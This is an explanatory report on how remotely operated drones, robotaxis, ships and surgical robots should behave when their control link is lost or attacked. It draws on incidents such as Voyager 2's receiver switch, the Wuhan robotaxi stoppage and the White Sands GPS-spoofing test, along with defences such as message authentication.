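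Functions also differ widely in how fast and reliable a link they need. Pang and colleagues cite a simulation by Bulusu and colleagues in which aircraft became more likely to get too close to each other once responses to air traffic control took longer than 30 seconds or the link lost more than 20% of messages. In another study they cite, fighter pilots in simulated dogfights began to do worse at a delay of only a quarter of a second. Better links seem worth paying for mainly where a person must respond quickly and software can't take over, such as when talking to a controller in busy airspace. Permission to release a weapon can usually wait longer, but it also has to come from a person, so even an aircraft that can fly without its link needs the link to receive it.

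## What should a vehicle do when the link is lost?

A drone may lose its signal for a few seconds because it has flown behind a ridge, or for the rest of its flight because its antenna has broken. The onboard computer detects the same loss of signal in both cases, so the designer has to decide how long the computer should wait before it treats the link as lost, and what it should do then.

### How long to wait

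Suppose a control station sends a renewal message every second and the link loses 10% of them, independently of each other. A timer of *n* seconds runs out whenever *n* renewals in a row go missing. If *p* is the loss rate, the average time between false alarms is

(1 − *p*ⁿ) / [(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ] seconds.

| Timer | Average time between false alarms | Distance without commands at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
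| 2 s | Just under 2 minutes | 28 m |
| 3 s | About 18 minutes | 42 m |
| 4 s | About 3 hours | 56 m |
| 5 s | About 31 hours | 69 m |

Each extra second a car waits before treating the link as lost makes false alarms about ten times rarer but lets the car travel another 14 metres without commands. With a five-second wait, a fleet of 1,000 cars would still have about 32 false alarms an hour, and each would cause a needless stop if the fallback is to stop in traffic.

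Real losses come in bursts, so the table overstates the benefit of long timers. A tunnel with no signal that takes 20 seconds to drive through will set off all four timers. A timer long enough to outlast the tunnel would let a car travel almost 280 metres without commands, which no remote driver could accept. Avoiding such places makes more sense. Brettin and colleagues describe a route planner by Neumeier and Facchi that sends remotely driven cars only along roads with a good enough network and slows them down according to the network's quality.

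How long a vehicle should wait before responding to a lost link depends mainly on how long the last command remains safe to follow. That may be less than a second for a steering command, several minutes for a drone cruising in empty airspace, and a week for a spacecraft. A vehicle can also respond in stages. Tao Zhang proposed in 2020 that a disconnected car should stop, pull over or enter some other safe mode depending on how long the disconnection has lasted. A remotely driven car might ease off the accelerator after half a second and start to brake after one, so that most false alarms would slow it only slightly.

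### Continue, hold, return, land or stop

| Fallback | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue along the planned route | Air traffic controllers know the route, or the car's own software does the driving | The route leads into a storm or airspace that has since closed |
| Hold position by hovering or circling | The outage is short and there is fuel to spare | Fuel is low, or the terrain there blocks the signal |
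| Return to the starting point | The way back is clear | A hill stands in the way, or the starting point is a ship that has moved |
| Land at once | A small drone is over empty ground | People, traffic or water are below |
| Stop | A slow vehicle is on a quiet road | Fast traffic is coming up behind, or an ambulance needs to pass |

Aeroplanes can't stop in the air, and a ship that stops its engines will drift. A one-knot current carries it about 300 metres in ten minutes, which is harmless in open sea but could put it on the rocks in a narrow channel. A ship therefore needs working engines, or an anchor and a suitable seabed, to stay in one place.

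A drone that holds position before returning home uses charge it may need for the trip. Suppose it is 6 km from home with ten minutes of charge and flies at 15 metres per second. The trip home takes 400 seconds, so it can hold for up to 200 seconds. In a headwind of 5 metres per second the trip takes the full ten minutes, and the drone has to leave at once. If it followed a fixed rule to hold for three minutes and then return, it would come down 1.8 km short. The software therefore has to calculate the holding time from the wind and the remaining charge.

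Many aircraft begin their lost-link routine by climbing, as the Predator B near Nogales was supposed to do. Climbing extends the line of sight to the ground station. Over flat ground, this range grows with the square root of the height, so an aircraft has to climb to four times its height to double its range. But the climb may also take it into airspace used by other aircraft.

Predictability matters as well. Controllers can keep other aircraft away from a drone that has lost its link only if they know where it will go. A drone that plans a new route each time might be harder to deal with than one that always follows the same route.

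For a robotaxi, continuing is often the best choice, because the software does the driving and the remote operator only advises it. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't resolve alone once every 200 minutes of driving, on average. If it loses the link ten minutes from its destination and drives on, it has about a 5% chance of getting stuck. If it drives to a car park one minute away, the chance is about 0.5%. If it stops in its lane at once, it will certainly obstruct traffic.

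### Voyager 2 and a week of silence

NASA's engineers gave the Voyager 2 probe a timer in case one of its two radio receivers broke. If no command arrived for a week, the onboard computer would treat the receiver in use as broken and switch to the other one.

In the spring of 1978, controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and sent its twin, Voyager 2, no commands for a week. On 5 April, Voyager 2's command-loss timer ran out, and its computer switched from a working receiver to the backup. The backup could no longer follow changes in the frequency of the signal from Earth, so the controllers' commands did not get through.

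About 12 hours later the computer switched back to the main receiver, which worked for half an hour and then failed permanently. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to run out again. On 13 April they reached the probe through the faulty backup by transmitting on the exact frequency it could receive. Voyager 2 has depended on the backup ever since, and engineers have to predict its frequency each time they send a command.

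The timer was built to take silence as a sign of a broken receiver, but in this case nobody had sent anything. Automatic renewals, like those that extend a lease on the steering, remove this ambiguity because the station sends them even when the operator has no command to give. But the same timer also saved the mission by switching the probe to its backup receiver when the main one really had failed, which no command from Earth could have done.

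### A helicopter on its way to Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in southern Maryland. A little over an hour into the flight, the operators lost the link. The helicopter should have followed a programmed lost-link procedure, but it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another control station, restored the link and brought the helicopter back undamaged. The Navy blamed a software problem and grounded its other Fire Scouts.

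The aircraft lost its link and its software did not carry out the procedure it had for that, so the fault here was not in the timer. Fallback software is unusually hard to trust because it runs when nobody can correct it, and on a good link it may not run for months. Engineers can partly address this by deliberately cutting the link over a test range, in different phases of flight and with other faults present. The crash near Nogales shows why tests should include other faults. That drone's lost-link routine did start, but it assumed the engine was running.

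Recovering the helicopter in Maryland depended on a second control station and on the aircraft still accepting commands once the link came back. If the link had stayed down, the operators could not have turned the helicopter round.

### A hundred stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode reported that some cars stood in fast lanes or on elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing, and that there were several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was hurt. A traffic officer in a video cited by The Standard said 100 or more cars were involved, while Carscoops gave a figure of about 200.

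One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides. His calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. So its steering, brakes and at least some of its driving software were working by then. If they had worked all along, the car could have reached the shoulder much earlier.

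The police notice, issued early on 1 April, gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. It did not say which system had failed or why. Press reports give two inconsistent accounts of the failure.

One explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that about half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded voice inside it blamed a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, an outside expert and professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a communication breakdown more than to a fault in the driving software. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking 100 days since the stoppage, stated as fact that lost communication with the cloud had triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot,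 but gave no source.

The other account is that the link worked and was used to send a bad order. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had told moving cars to stop where they were to collect data. Carscoops attributed the same story to an unnamed source.

The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the cars lost the link, they needed a fallback that took them out of traffic. If engineers ordered them to stop, that fallback would not have helped, because the link was never lost. The cars would have needed to check whether the place was safe before obeying, as American companies say their cars do with remote advice. Baidu would also have needed a rule that no single command can stop a whole fleet. In both cases, it helps to have the software treat "stop" as "stop at the next safe place" unless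 something is about to hit the car.

In April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings on the stoppage, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported in August that Apollo Go's cars were back in three districts, although China had meanwhile frozen new robotaxi licences. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. The stoppage is good evidence of what happens when many cars stop in traffic at once, but we can't learn much from it about lost links until investigators publish a cause.

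### Does a stop in a traffic lane count?

SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop, so a robotaxi stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road might meet it.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to close that gap by adding a minimum standard that a stop must meet. He has been pressing for one for four years. His test compares the car with a human driver. If a car waiting for remote assistance drives on safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, it belongs in level 4, the level for vehicles that handle their own fallback. If it "would simply pause in an active lane" as no human driver would, Smith thinks it arguably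 belongs in level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so a level 3 label would imply that the car is not ready to run without a driver.

The best reply comes from SAE's own standard. Its notes include a stop in the vehicle's current path as one way to reach a minimal risk condition, because the right manoeuvre depends on what has failed and where. A car with a broken steering motor can't pull over, and one with a failed camera may be more dangerous crossing two lanes than standing still. The title of the international standard ISO 23793-1 also includes "in-lane stop" as a type of minimal risk manoeuvre. An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press similarly defended the stops in Wuhan as a deliberate safety strategy, probably triggered by a self-check.

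However, SAE's standard also gives stopping in lane as an example of a failure mitigation strategy, which the standard distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition, as Brettin and colleagues point out. The same stop can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether the driving software selected it or could no longer do anything else, and other road users can't tell which.

Brettin and colleagues also distinguish minimal risk from safety. A stop may be the least dangerous option available and still be too dangerous to accept. Smith reports that SAE may soon rename the "minimal risk condition" the "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets. The new name would set a lower standard, since almost any stop mitigates some risk.

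The first danger of stopping in a lane is being hit from behind while braking. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind hits the one in front whenever its driver's reaction time is longer than the gap in seconds, so a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will crash. Several of Brettin's group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the cars braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and judged straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions. British guidance on remote operation, BSI Flex 1886, calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

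The other part of the risk grows for as long as the car stands in the lane. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and each has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a stationary car. The chance of a collision is about 0.3% after two minutes and about 18% after two hours. If pulling over carries a one in 1,000 chance of a crash, it is safer than staying put whenever the wait would exceed 36 seconds. These rates are invented, but they show why an in-lane stop is easier to defend when help is seconds away, which nobody can promise after the link is lost.

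Smith's test seems right for this case. It allows a broken-down car to stop in its lane, because a human driver whose engine dies also stops there. But a lost link damages neither the steering nor the cameras, and a competent driver would not stop in traffic just because their phone had lost its signal. Stopping for a lost link is excusable only if the software had already met a scene it couldn't handle and was relying on the remote operator to get through it.

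### Eleven cases of stopping badly

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and city documents to argue that stopping is not always safe. They sorted the incidents by which part of the driving system needed improvement: perception, planning, control or a combination.

In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, and none could move out of the way. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Also in Austin, in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. None of these cars hit anything, so a safety record that counts only crashes would omit all three incidents.

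Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that 11 cases are a small sample, and that without a central reporting system nobody has a complete record of such incidents. They also don't say how many stops caused no trouble, so we can't tell from these cases how often stopping fails. Some of the cases aren't really about stopping. In one, a car drove away from police officers, and in another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Tandon and colleagues don't describe any of the 11 as a lost link.

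A 2023 crash in San Francisco counts against a rule that a car should always get out of its lane. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. Tandon and colleagues blame the robotaxi's sudden stop for making her injuries worse, but it then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about six metres. It would have done less harm by staying in its lane. A minimum standard for the minimal risk condition therefore has to require the car to check around and underneath itself before it moves, as well as specify where it should stop.

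The remedies that Tandon and colleagues propose mostly involve more interaction with people, including remote assistance and software that understands gestures and spoken instructions. Remote assistance is no help when the link is down, but a police officer at the roadside can still wave a car forward. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. It was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and smoke or heavy rain would make the task harder. An error rate of about 3% is also high for a command to drive into a junction. Still, this approach would let people nearby help a disconnected car, which most lost-link designs do not allow for.

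### Remote operation only where the car can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the link. This rule extends the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions (such as roads, speeds and weather) for which engineers have designed a driving system. Companies usually define such a domain for remote operation by measuring where the network is good.

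They give the example of a car on a road with a limit of 80 km/h:

| Weather | Can the driving software drive? | Can the car stop safely without the link? | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Rain | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Snow | No | No | Forbidden |

A car sets off in sunshine, driven by its own software. When rain begins, a remote operator takes over. If the link then fails, a dedicated onboard system brings the car to a suitable stop. Because this system does not have to drive to the destination in the rain, it is easier to build than software that could. If snow begins, the car has to stop while it is still within its permitted conditions. An authority might therefore allow the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

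Without this rule, a company might also use remote operators in snow, and a car that lost its link there would be as helpless as the one at the roadworks.

The proposal also means that the company has to prove that its stopping system works, rather than that the mobile network will never fail. Nobody can prove the latter, but engineers can test a stopping system on a track and in simulation. A weak signal then becomes a problem of service quality, leading to slower driving or a cancelled trip.

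An older method, the *free corridor*, requires less of the vehicle. The remote driver keeps a stretch of road ahead clear so that the car can brake within it if the link fails. At 50 km/h, with a one-second timer and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, the corridor must be about 46 metres long. At 20 km/h, 11 metres is enough. The method prevents the car from hitting anything that was visible when the link failed, but it does not protect the driver behind.

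The proposal's weak points are mostly in what it leaves open. Brettin and colleagues have tested nothing yet, and they don't design the stopping system. They also don't say what counts as an adequate stop, so their definition doesn't settle the argument over traffic lanes. They would have a dedicated system perform the manoeuvre, whereas ISO 23793-1 assigns it to the driving software. The four researchers disclose that one of them works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. The proposal would limit where such a company could drive, but the company would not have to prove that its network is safe.

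The car also has to recognise the edge of its domain before crossing it. At 80 km/h, a car that takes 30 seconds to classify sleet as snow will be almost 700 metres into conditions where nobody has shown that it can stop safely. Brettin and colleagues accept that unnoticed crossings will happen, and that a link failure at that moment would leave the car in the undefined state they set out to remove. They also consider leaving the domain on purpose, for example to rescue people from a flood. An operator might reasonably take that risk, but would have to know that the car might not be able to stop safely if the link failed.

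## What changes when someone attacks the link?

A ridge or a power cut breaks the control link regardless of what the vehicle is doing, but an attacker can wait for the moment when a break does the most harm. Some attacks leave the link working, but the vehicle may be receiving messages from someone else, or the operator may be sending sensible commands to a vehicle that has miscalculated its position.

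| Attack | What happens | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio noise drowns the signal, so messages stop arriving | A signal that is harder to drown, a cable, or software that can do without the link |
| Interception | An outsider sees the video or reads the commands | Encryption |
| Forged or replayed commands | The vehicle receives false commands, or old genuine ones | Message authentication, with counters or timestamps |
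| False satellite positions, called spoofing | The navigation receiver calculates the wrong position while the control link works normally | Navigation sensors that don't use satellites |

Encrypting a link doesn't make it harder to jam, and authenticated commands can't correct a drone's navigation receiver when the position it reports is off by 5 km.

Intercepting the link can do harm even if the vehicle still obeys its operator. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that soldiers in Ukraine could watch an attacking drone's analogue video on a portable receiver and see what it was about to hit. Digital video has since made this much harder.

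### Checksums, authentication and counters

To catch accidental damage, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly damaged messages. But it doesn't stop forgery, because a forger can use the same rule to calculate the right checksum for a false message.

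Message authentication adds a secret key that only the control station and the vehicle hold. The station calculates a tag from the message and the key, and the vehicle checks the tag with its own copy. A forger without the key has to guess the tag. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every 32-bit tag would take about 50 days, and trying every 64-bit tag would take more than 500 million years.

An attacker could still record a genuine "descend" command and send it again later, with its valid tag. To prevent this, the station numbers its messages and includes each number when it calculates the tag. The vehicle then rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted.

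A counter doesn't show how old a message is, however. If an attacker holds back a command for ten seconds and nothing newer has arrived, the vehicle will still accept its number. A timestamp shows the delay, but only if the operator's and vehicle's clocks agree. If the vehicle sets its clock by navigation satellites, false satellite signals could make it reject genuine commands as out of date.

### A surgical robot that ignored its surgeon

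In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the connection between a control console and the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot built for research. Twenty engineering students had to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of an exercise for trainee surgeons.

When the researchers altered commands on their way to the robot, the students adjusted surprisingly quickly, within about 1.5 seconds, even when the change completely inverted the arms' movements. But random mixtures of changes made them drop blocks or set off the emergency stop. Delays slowed them down more. The task took about five times as long on average, though the published times cover only three people.

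The researchers could also take over the robot completely. The Raven numbered its messages but did not authenticate them, so it accepted commands from any source. Forged commands made the operator's commands look out of date, so the robot executed the forgeries and ignored the operator.

A single forged command could also trigger the emergency stop, which protects the patient by halting the robot if an arm is about to move too fast or leave its permitted area. The researchers kept the robot from restarting by repeating the command, which would have made an operation impossible.

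Bonaci and colleagues say the missing check on the sender was almost certainly an oversight, and the Raven was a research machine, so the results don't show that hospital robots had the same fault. The remedy was to encrypt the traffic with a standard method, which caused no noticeable rise in processor use and took about 3 megabytes of extra memory. They measured this on a separate computer between the console and the robot, so the figures for a finished product might differ somewhat.

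They doubt that a system could encrypt all its video quickly enough, but recommend authenticating every message as a minimum on any public network. They also suggest that checksums would have prevented the altered commands, but anyone can recalculate a checksum, so this protects only against an attacker who doesn't.

### The false climb at White Sands

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team showed that an outsider could move a civilian drone without sending it any commands. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which the team carried out at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a ten-pound drone similar to those police forces used, hovering about 18 metres above the ground.

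The team broadcast false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The drone's receiver calculated that the drone was drifting from its position, so the autopilot flew it the opposite way. When the signals indicated a climb, the drone dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control.

The drone had an altimeter and ignored the height given by GPS, which should have protected it from a false climb. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate its height, and false speed readings were enough to force it down. An independent sensor helps only if the software compares its readings with the satellite data and is programmed to respond correctly when they disagree.

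The team claimed only short-term control. To steer a drone precisely in this way, the attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment, so crashing it is much easier than stealing it. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). Expertise was harder to find, though Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a device from scratch within a year.

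They thought no defence was foolproof. Satellites could add a digital signature to their signals, but in 2012 the proposals for civilian GPS were years from use and would have left five minutes between checks of each signal. A receiver can measure radio power, but it may miss false signals that are only slightly stronger than the real ones. Extra antennas can help detect false signals but add cost.

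Motion sensors on the drone don't depend on outside signals, but the position calculated from them becomes less accurate over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the calculated position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The sensors can expose a sudden false jump in the reported position, but after ten minutes they can't show whether a 500-metre disagreement comes from an attacker or from their own error. Matching camera images of the ground against a stored map could correct the calculated position, at least in clear weather.

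Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring non-recreational civilian drones over 18 pounds to resist or detect false signals in four standard tests. This rule would not have covered the ten-pound drone they had just brought down.

### What happened to the RQ-170?

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA was operating. The drone had only minor damage, and nobody has publicly established how Iran captured it.

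The best-known explanation rests on the account of an unnamed Iranian engineer who spoke to the Christian Science Monitor. He said Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. According to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), he placed the drone over Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border.

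The US military blamed a malfunction, as Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reported, and a senior official told Fox News that the engineer's claim was "ludicrous". These officials had an obvious interest in denying that Iran could steal their drones, but independent commentators, including the law professor Jack Goldsmith, were doubtful too. Several American experts said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles.

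Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They mention a conjecture that the drone was programmed to switch to civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals. If so, part of the Iranian story could be true, because Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civilian ones. But there is no public evidence that the drone worked that way. Inside GNSS noted that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss, so neither the malfunction nor the hijacking is confirmed.

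### When the attacker chooses the fallback

The engineer told the Monitor that jamming forces the drone into autopilot, and that "this is where the bird loses its brain", as Silicon UK quoted him. The weakness he described is real, whether or not this happened to the RQ-170. An attacker who can jam the link can trigger the fallback and, if they know how it works, prepare for it.

A drone that always flies straight home when it loses its link can lead an enemy to its operator. A jammer can choose where to bring down a drone that lands at once, or which street to block with a robotaxi that stops in its lane. Suppose a drone spends two minutes of a one-hour flight over a place where landing would be dangerous. A single link failure at a random moment has a one in 30 chance of happening there, but a jammer can make sure that it does.

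A jammer also changes the comparison between consent and veto. When failures are random and the operator rarely refuses, consent is safer only if a bad action does far more harm than missing a good one. But a jammer that can block one exchange, and can tell which one matters, would block the approval of a good action under a consent rule or the refusal of a bad action under a veto rule. How often the operator refuses then no longer matters, so consent is safer whenever a bad action does more harm than a missed good one. This makes the case for consent much stronger for functions that an enemy would want to trigger.

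Air traffic controllers want a drone's lost-link route to be predictable, but it is more secure if an attacker can't predict it. A drone could carry several approved routes and choose one when the link fails, if controllers had all of them in advance and kept them confidential. It could also check for signs of why the link failed. Strong radio noise suggests jamming, whereas a signal that gradually fades suggests distance or terrain. A drone that detects jamming might do better to leave the area than to hover or land there.

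Shepard and colleagues propose that a drone fall back to navigating without GPS once it detects false GPS signals. The same precaution makes sense after a lost link, because an attacker who can jam the link may also be able to fake GPS signals.

### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these defences on a larger scale than any trial could. Earlier in the war, the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. The drone losses include those Russia shot down, so they don't measure the effect of jamming alone.

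Most of the interference seems to be noise. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found that Russian forces were far better at jamming signals than at systematically faking them, and identified the video link as an acute weakness. Almost all small attack drones need video because their pilots steer by it.

Both armies first tried to keep their radio links working. Molloy reports that in 2023 small attack drones mainly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front couldn't cover the whole range. Many digital links also hop rapidly between frequencies.

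The next step was to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, documented the first Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, though one of Molloy's interviewees said his Ukrainian company had built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000.

*Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of fiber-optic drones to August 2024, after Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops there relied on one supply road. Over the next seven months, Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, and its forces withdrew in March 2025. Sutea thinks fiber-optic drones contributed to both the losses and the withdrawal. This is plausible, but the figures can't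 separate their effect from that of artillery, other drones and the poor supply route.

Estimates of how common these drones are vary widely. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian military analyst put them at no more than 15% of all drones along the front in January. Ukraine's former defence minister said the army had received 352,000 since July 2025. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The January figure covers the whole front and the September figure covers only the National Guard, so the increase across the front was probably smaller. The technique is also spreading to other aircraft. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported in November that Russia was using more cable-controlled Molniyas,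 small fixed-wing attack drones.

A cable can't be jammed, but it can snag or break. Typical ranges were 15 to 25 km in January, though some drones now reach 40 or 50 km. The spool can weigh more than a kilogram, so the drone can carry less else. In the woods of Kursk, drones had to fly slowly to avoid catching their cables on trees, and soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Ukrainian soldiers complained to Ukrainska Pravda about problems with the spools, and one commander said his crew had driven under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

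Fibre has also become expensive. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, put the price of good fibre at nearly $30 a kilometre, up from about $4 in the spring. The fibre for a drone with a 30 km range therefore costs almost $1,000, and some Ukrainian manufacturers are considering a return to radio through Starlink satellite terminals. Russia also uses jam-resistant radios that form a mesh, a network in which each radio can pass on messages for the others, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*.

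Other designers have reduced the need for a link. Some small drones now have software that guides them through the last part of an attack, so jamming near the target no longer stops them. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes larger strike drones that home in on targets semi-autonomously and have a range of 30 to 200 km, such as the US-developed Hornet. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by drones of this range in May 2026, so Ukraine uses them in quantity, but we can't tell from the count how many drones missed or how many strikes would have failed without the software.

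Jamming has therefore pushed designers in opposite directions. Some use a cable so that a person can steer until impact, while others use onboard guidance so that the drone steers itself over the last stretch. Whether a weapon may guide itself this way is partly a legal question, but jamming makes it harder to insist on human control until impact, because a drone that needs that control may never reach its target.

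### Rejecting the rightful operator

A vehicle can resist hijacking by rejecting any command that looks suspicious, but it may then also reject legitimate commands from its operator. The Raven, for example, rejected its operator's genuine commands as out of date. Authentication prevents the attack that caused this, but it can also lock the operator out. If a control station restarts and its counter resets to zero, a vehicle that strictly checks the counter will reject every command the station sends.

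Authentication also can't detect an attacker who has stolen the key or broken into the control station. To catch one, the software has to judge whether a command is unusual, which produces false alarms. For example, a detector might reject 99% of hostile sessions but also 0.1% of genuine ones.

| Share of sessions that are hostile | Hostile sessions rejected, per 100,000 | Genuine sessions rejected, per 100,000 |
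|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 99 |

At a delivery company that is rarely attacked, about 99% of the detector's rejections would block the company's own operators. On a battlefield, where attacks are more common, ten out of 11 rejections by the same detector would be correct.

The dilemma is hardest for the view that the machine should act only on human authorisation, because control then depends on identifying the right human. A check that is too lax gives a thief full control, but one that is too strict stops anyone from authorising anything, and the vehicle carries on with its last instructions.

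If a vehicle shifts control to whichever party can act better, an attacker might also be able to influence that decision. The switcher that Zhang, Liu and Li built for a robot arm uses delay and lost messages to help decide who should have control. An attacker who can cause delays might push control to the software and then mislead it with false positions. The measurements used to make the decision therefore need as much protection as the commands.

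If the machine keeps control and the human only advises, someone who hijacks the link can only give bad advice. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, so a forged steering command would have no effect. The vehicle can also reject a path that its sensors show to be unsafe. But a false answer to the vehicle's factual question would be as hard to catch as the mistaken "No" in Austin. A false satellite position would also mislead the software directly.

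Bonaci and colleagues suggest several ways to make rejection less risky. Remote operation usually has staff at both ends, who can exchange a secret by phone and use it to authenticate the link. The same method could restore access for an operator whom the vehicle has locked out, if someone is near the vehicle or it has a second link. They also want software to raise an alarm when it detects two competing streams of commands, although only authentication can show which stream is genuine.

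They also propose limiting how fast a robot processes commands, so that a sudden burst can't make it move dangerously. Designers could extend this idea by restricting what a suspect command may do instead of rejecting it. A drone might accept a gentle turn from a doubtful source but require new proof of identity before it descends or changes its destination. A rightful operator whose commands looked suspect would then lose only some control.

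Exempting "stop" from these checks is dangerous, as the Raven's emergency stop shows, even though stopping seems safe and an operator may need it urgently. A robotaxi could treat a doubtful "stop" as an order to pull over, and halt in its lane only if the command passes the full check.

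## What the rules for air, sea, road and weapons require

Drones, ships and robotaxis are already operating, so regulators have had to decide who holds control while engineers still disagree. Some of their rules already bind manufacturers or armed forces. The code for ships is voluntary and will probably stay so until 2032, and China's new traffic law is only a draft.

### The remote pilot in command

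Annex 6 to ICAO's founding convention covers the operation of aircraft, and its new Part IV covers international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. Part IV became effective in July 2024 and applies from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Operators will need a special certificate, which ICAO compares to the one airlines hold. The catalogue entry for ICAO's *Annex 6* lists flight operations, communication equipment, maintenance and the remote flight crew among its subjects. Part IV covers only aircraft with certified airworthiness, so it doesn't apply to someone flying a small camera drone.

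The pilot's authority comes from an older rule in Annex 2, the rules of the air. It makes the pilot in command, including a remote one, responsible for the flight whether or not that pilot is handling the controls, and gives the pilot the final say over the aircraft. An autopilot may do nearly all the flying, but ICAO's guidance puts aircraft that allow no pilot intervention in a separate category, outside this framework. Aviation therefore treats the machine as acting on human authorisation, in the broad sense that one approval can cover a whole route.

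The link standards in Annex 10 fit this view, because only the remote pilot can end the lost link state, and until then the aircraft flies a route that somebody approved before take-off. Automatic collision avoidance is the main exception.

In a statement quoted by Unmanned Airspace, ICAO said its provisions on licensing, airworthiness, operator certificates and safety management were in place. It was still finalising those on link procedures and systems, detecting and avoiding other aircraft, interception, and the use of ordinary airports. An operator can therefore be certified before states have agreed on a common procedure for a lost link.

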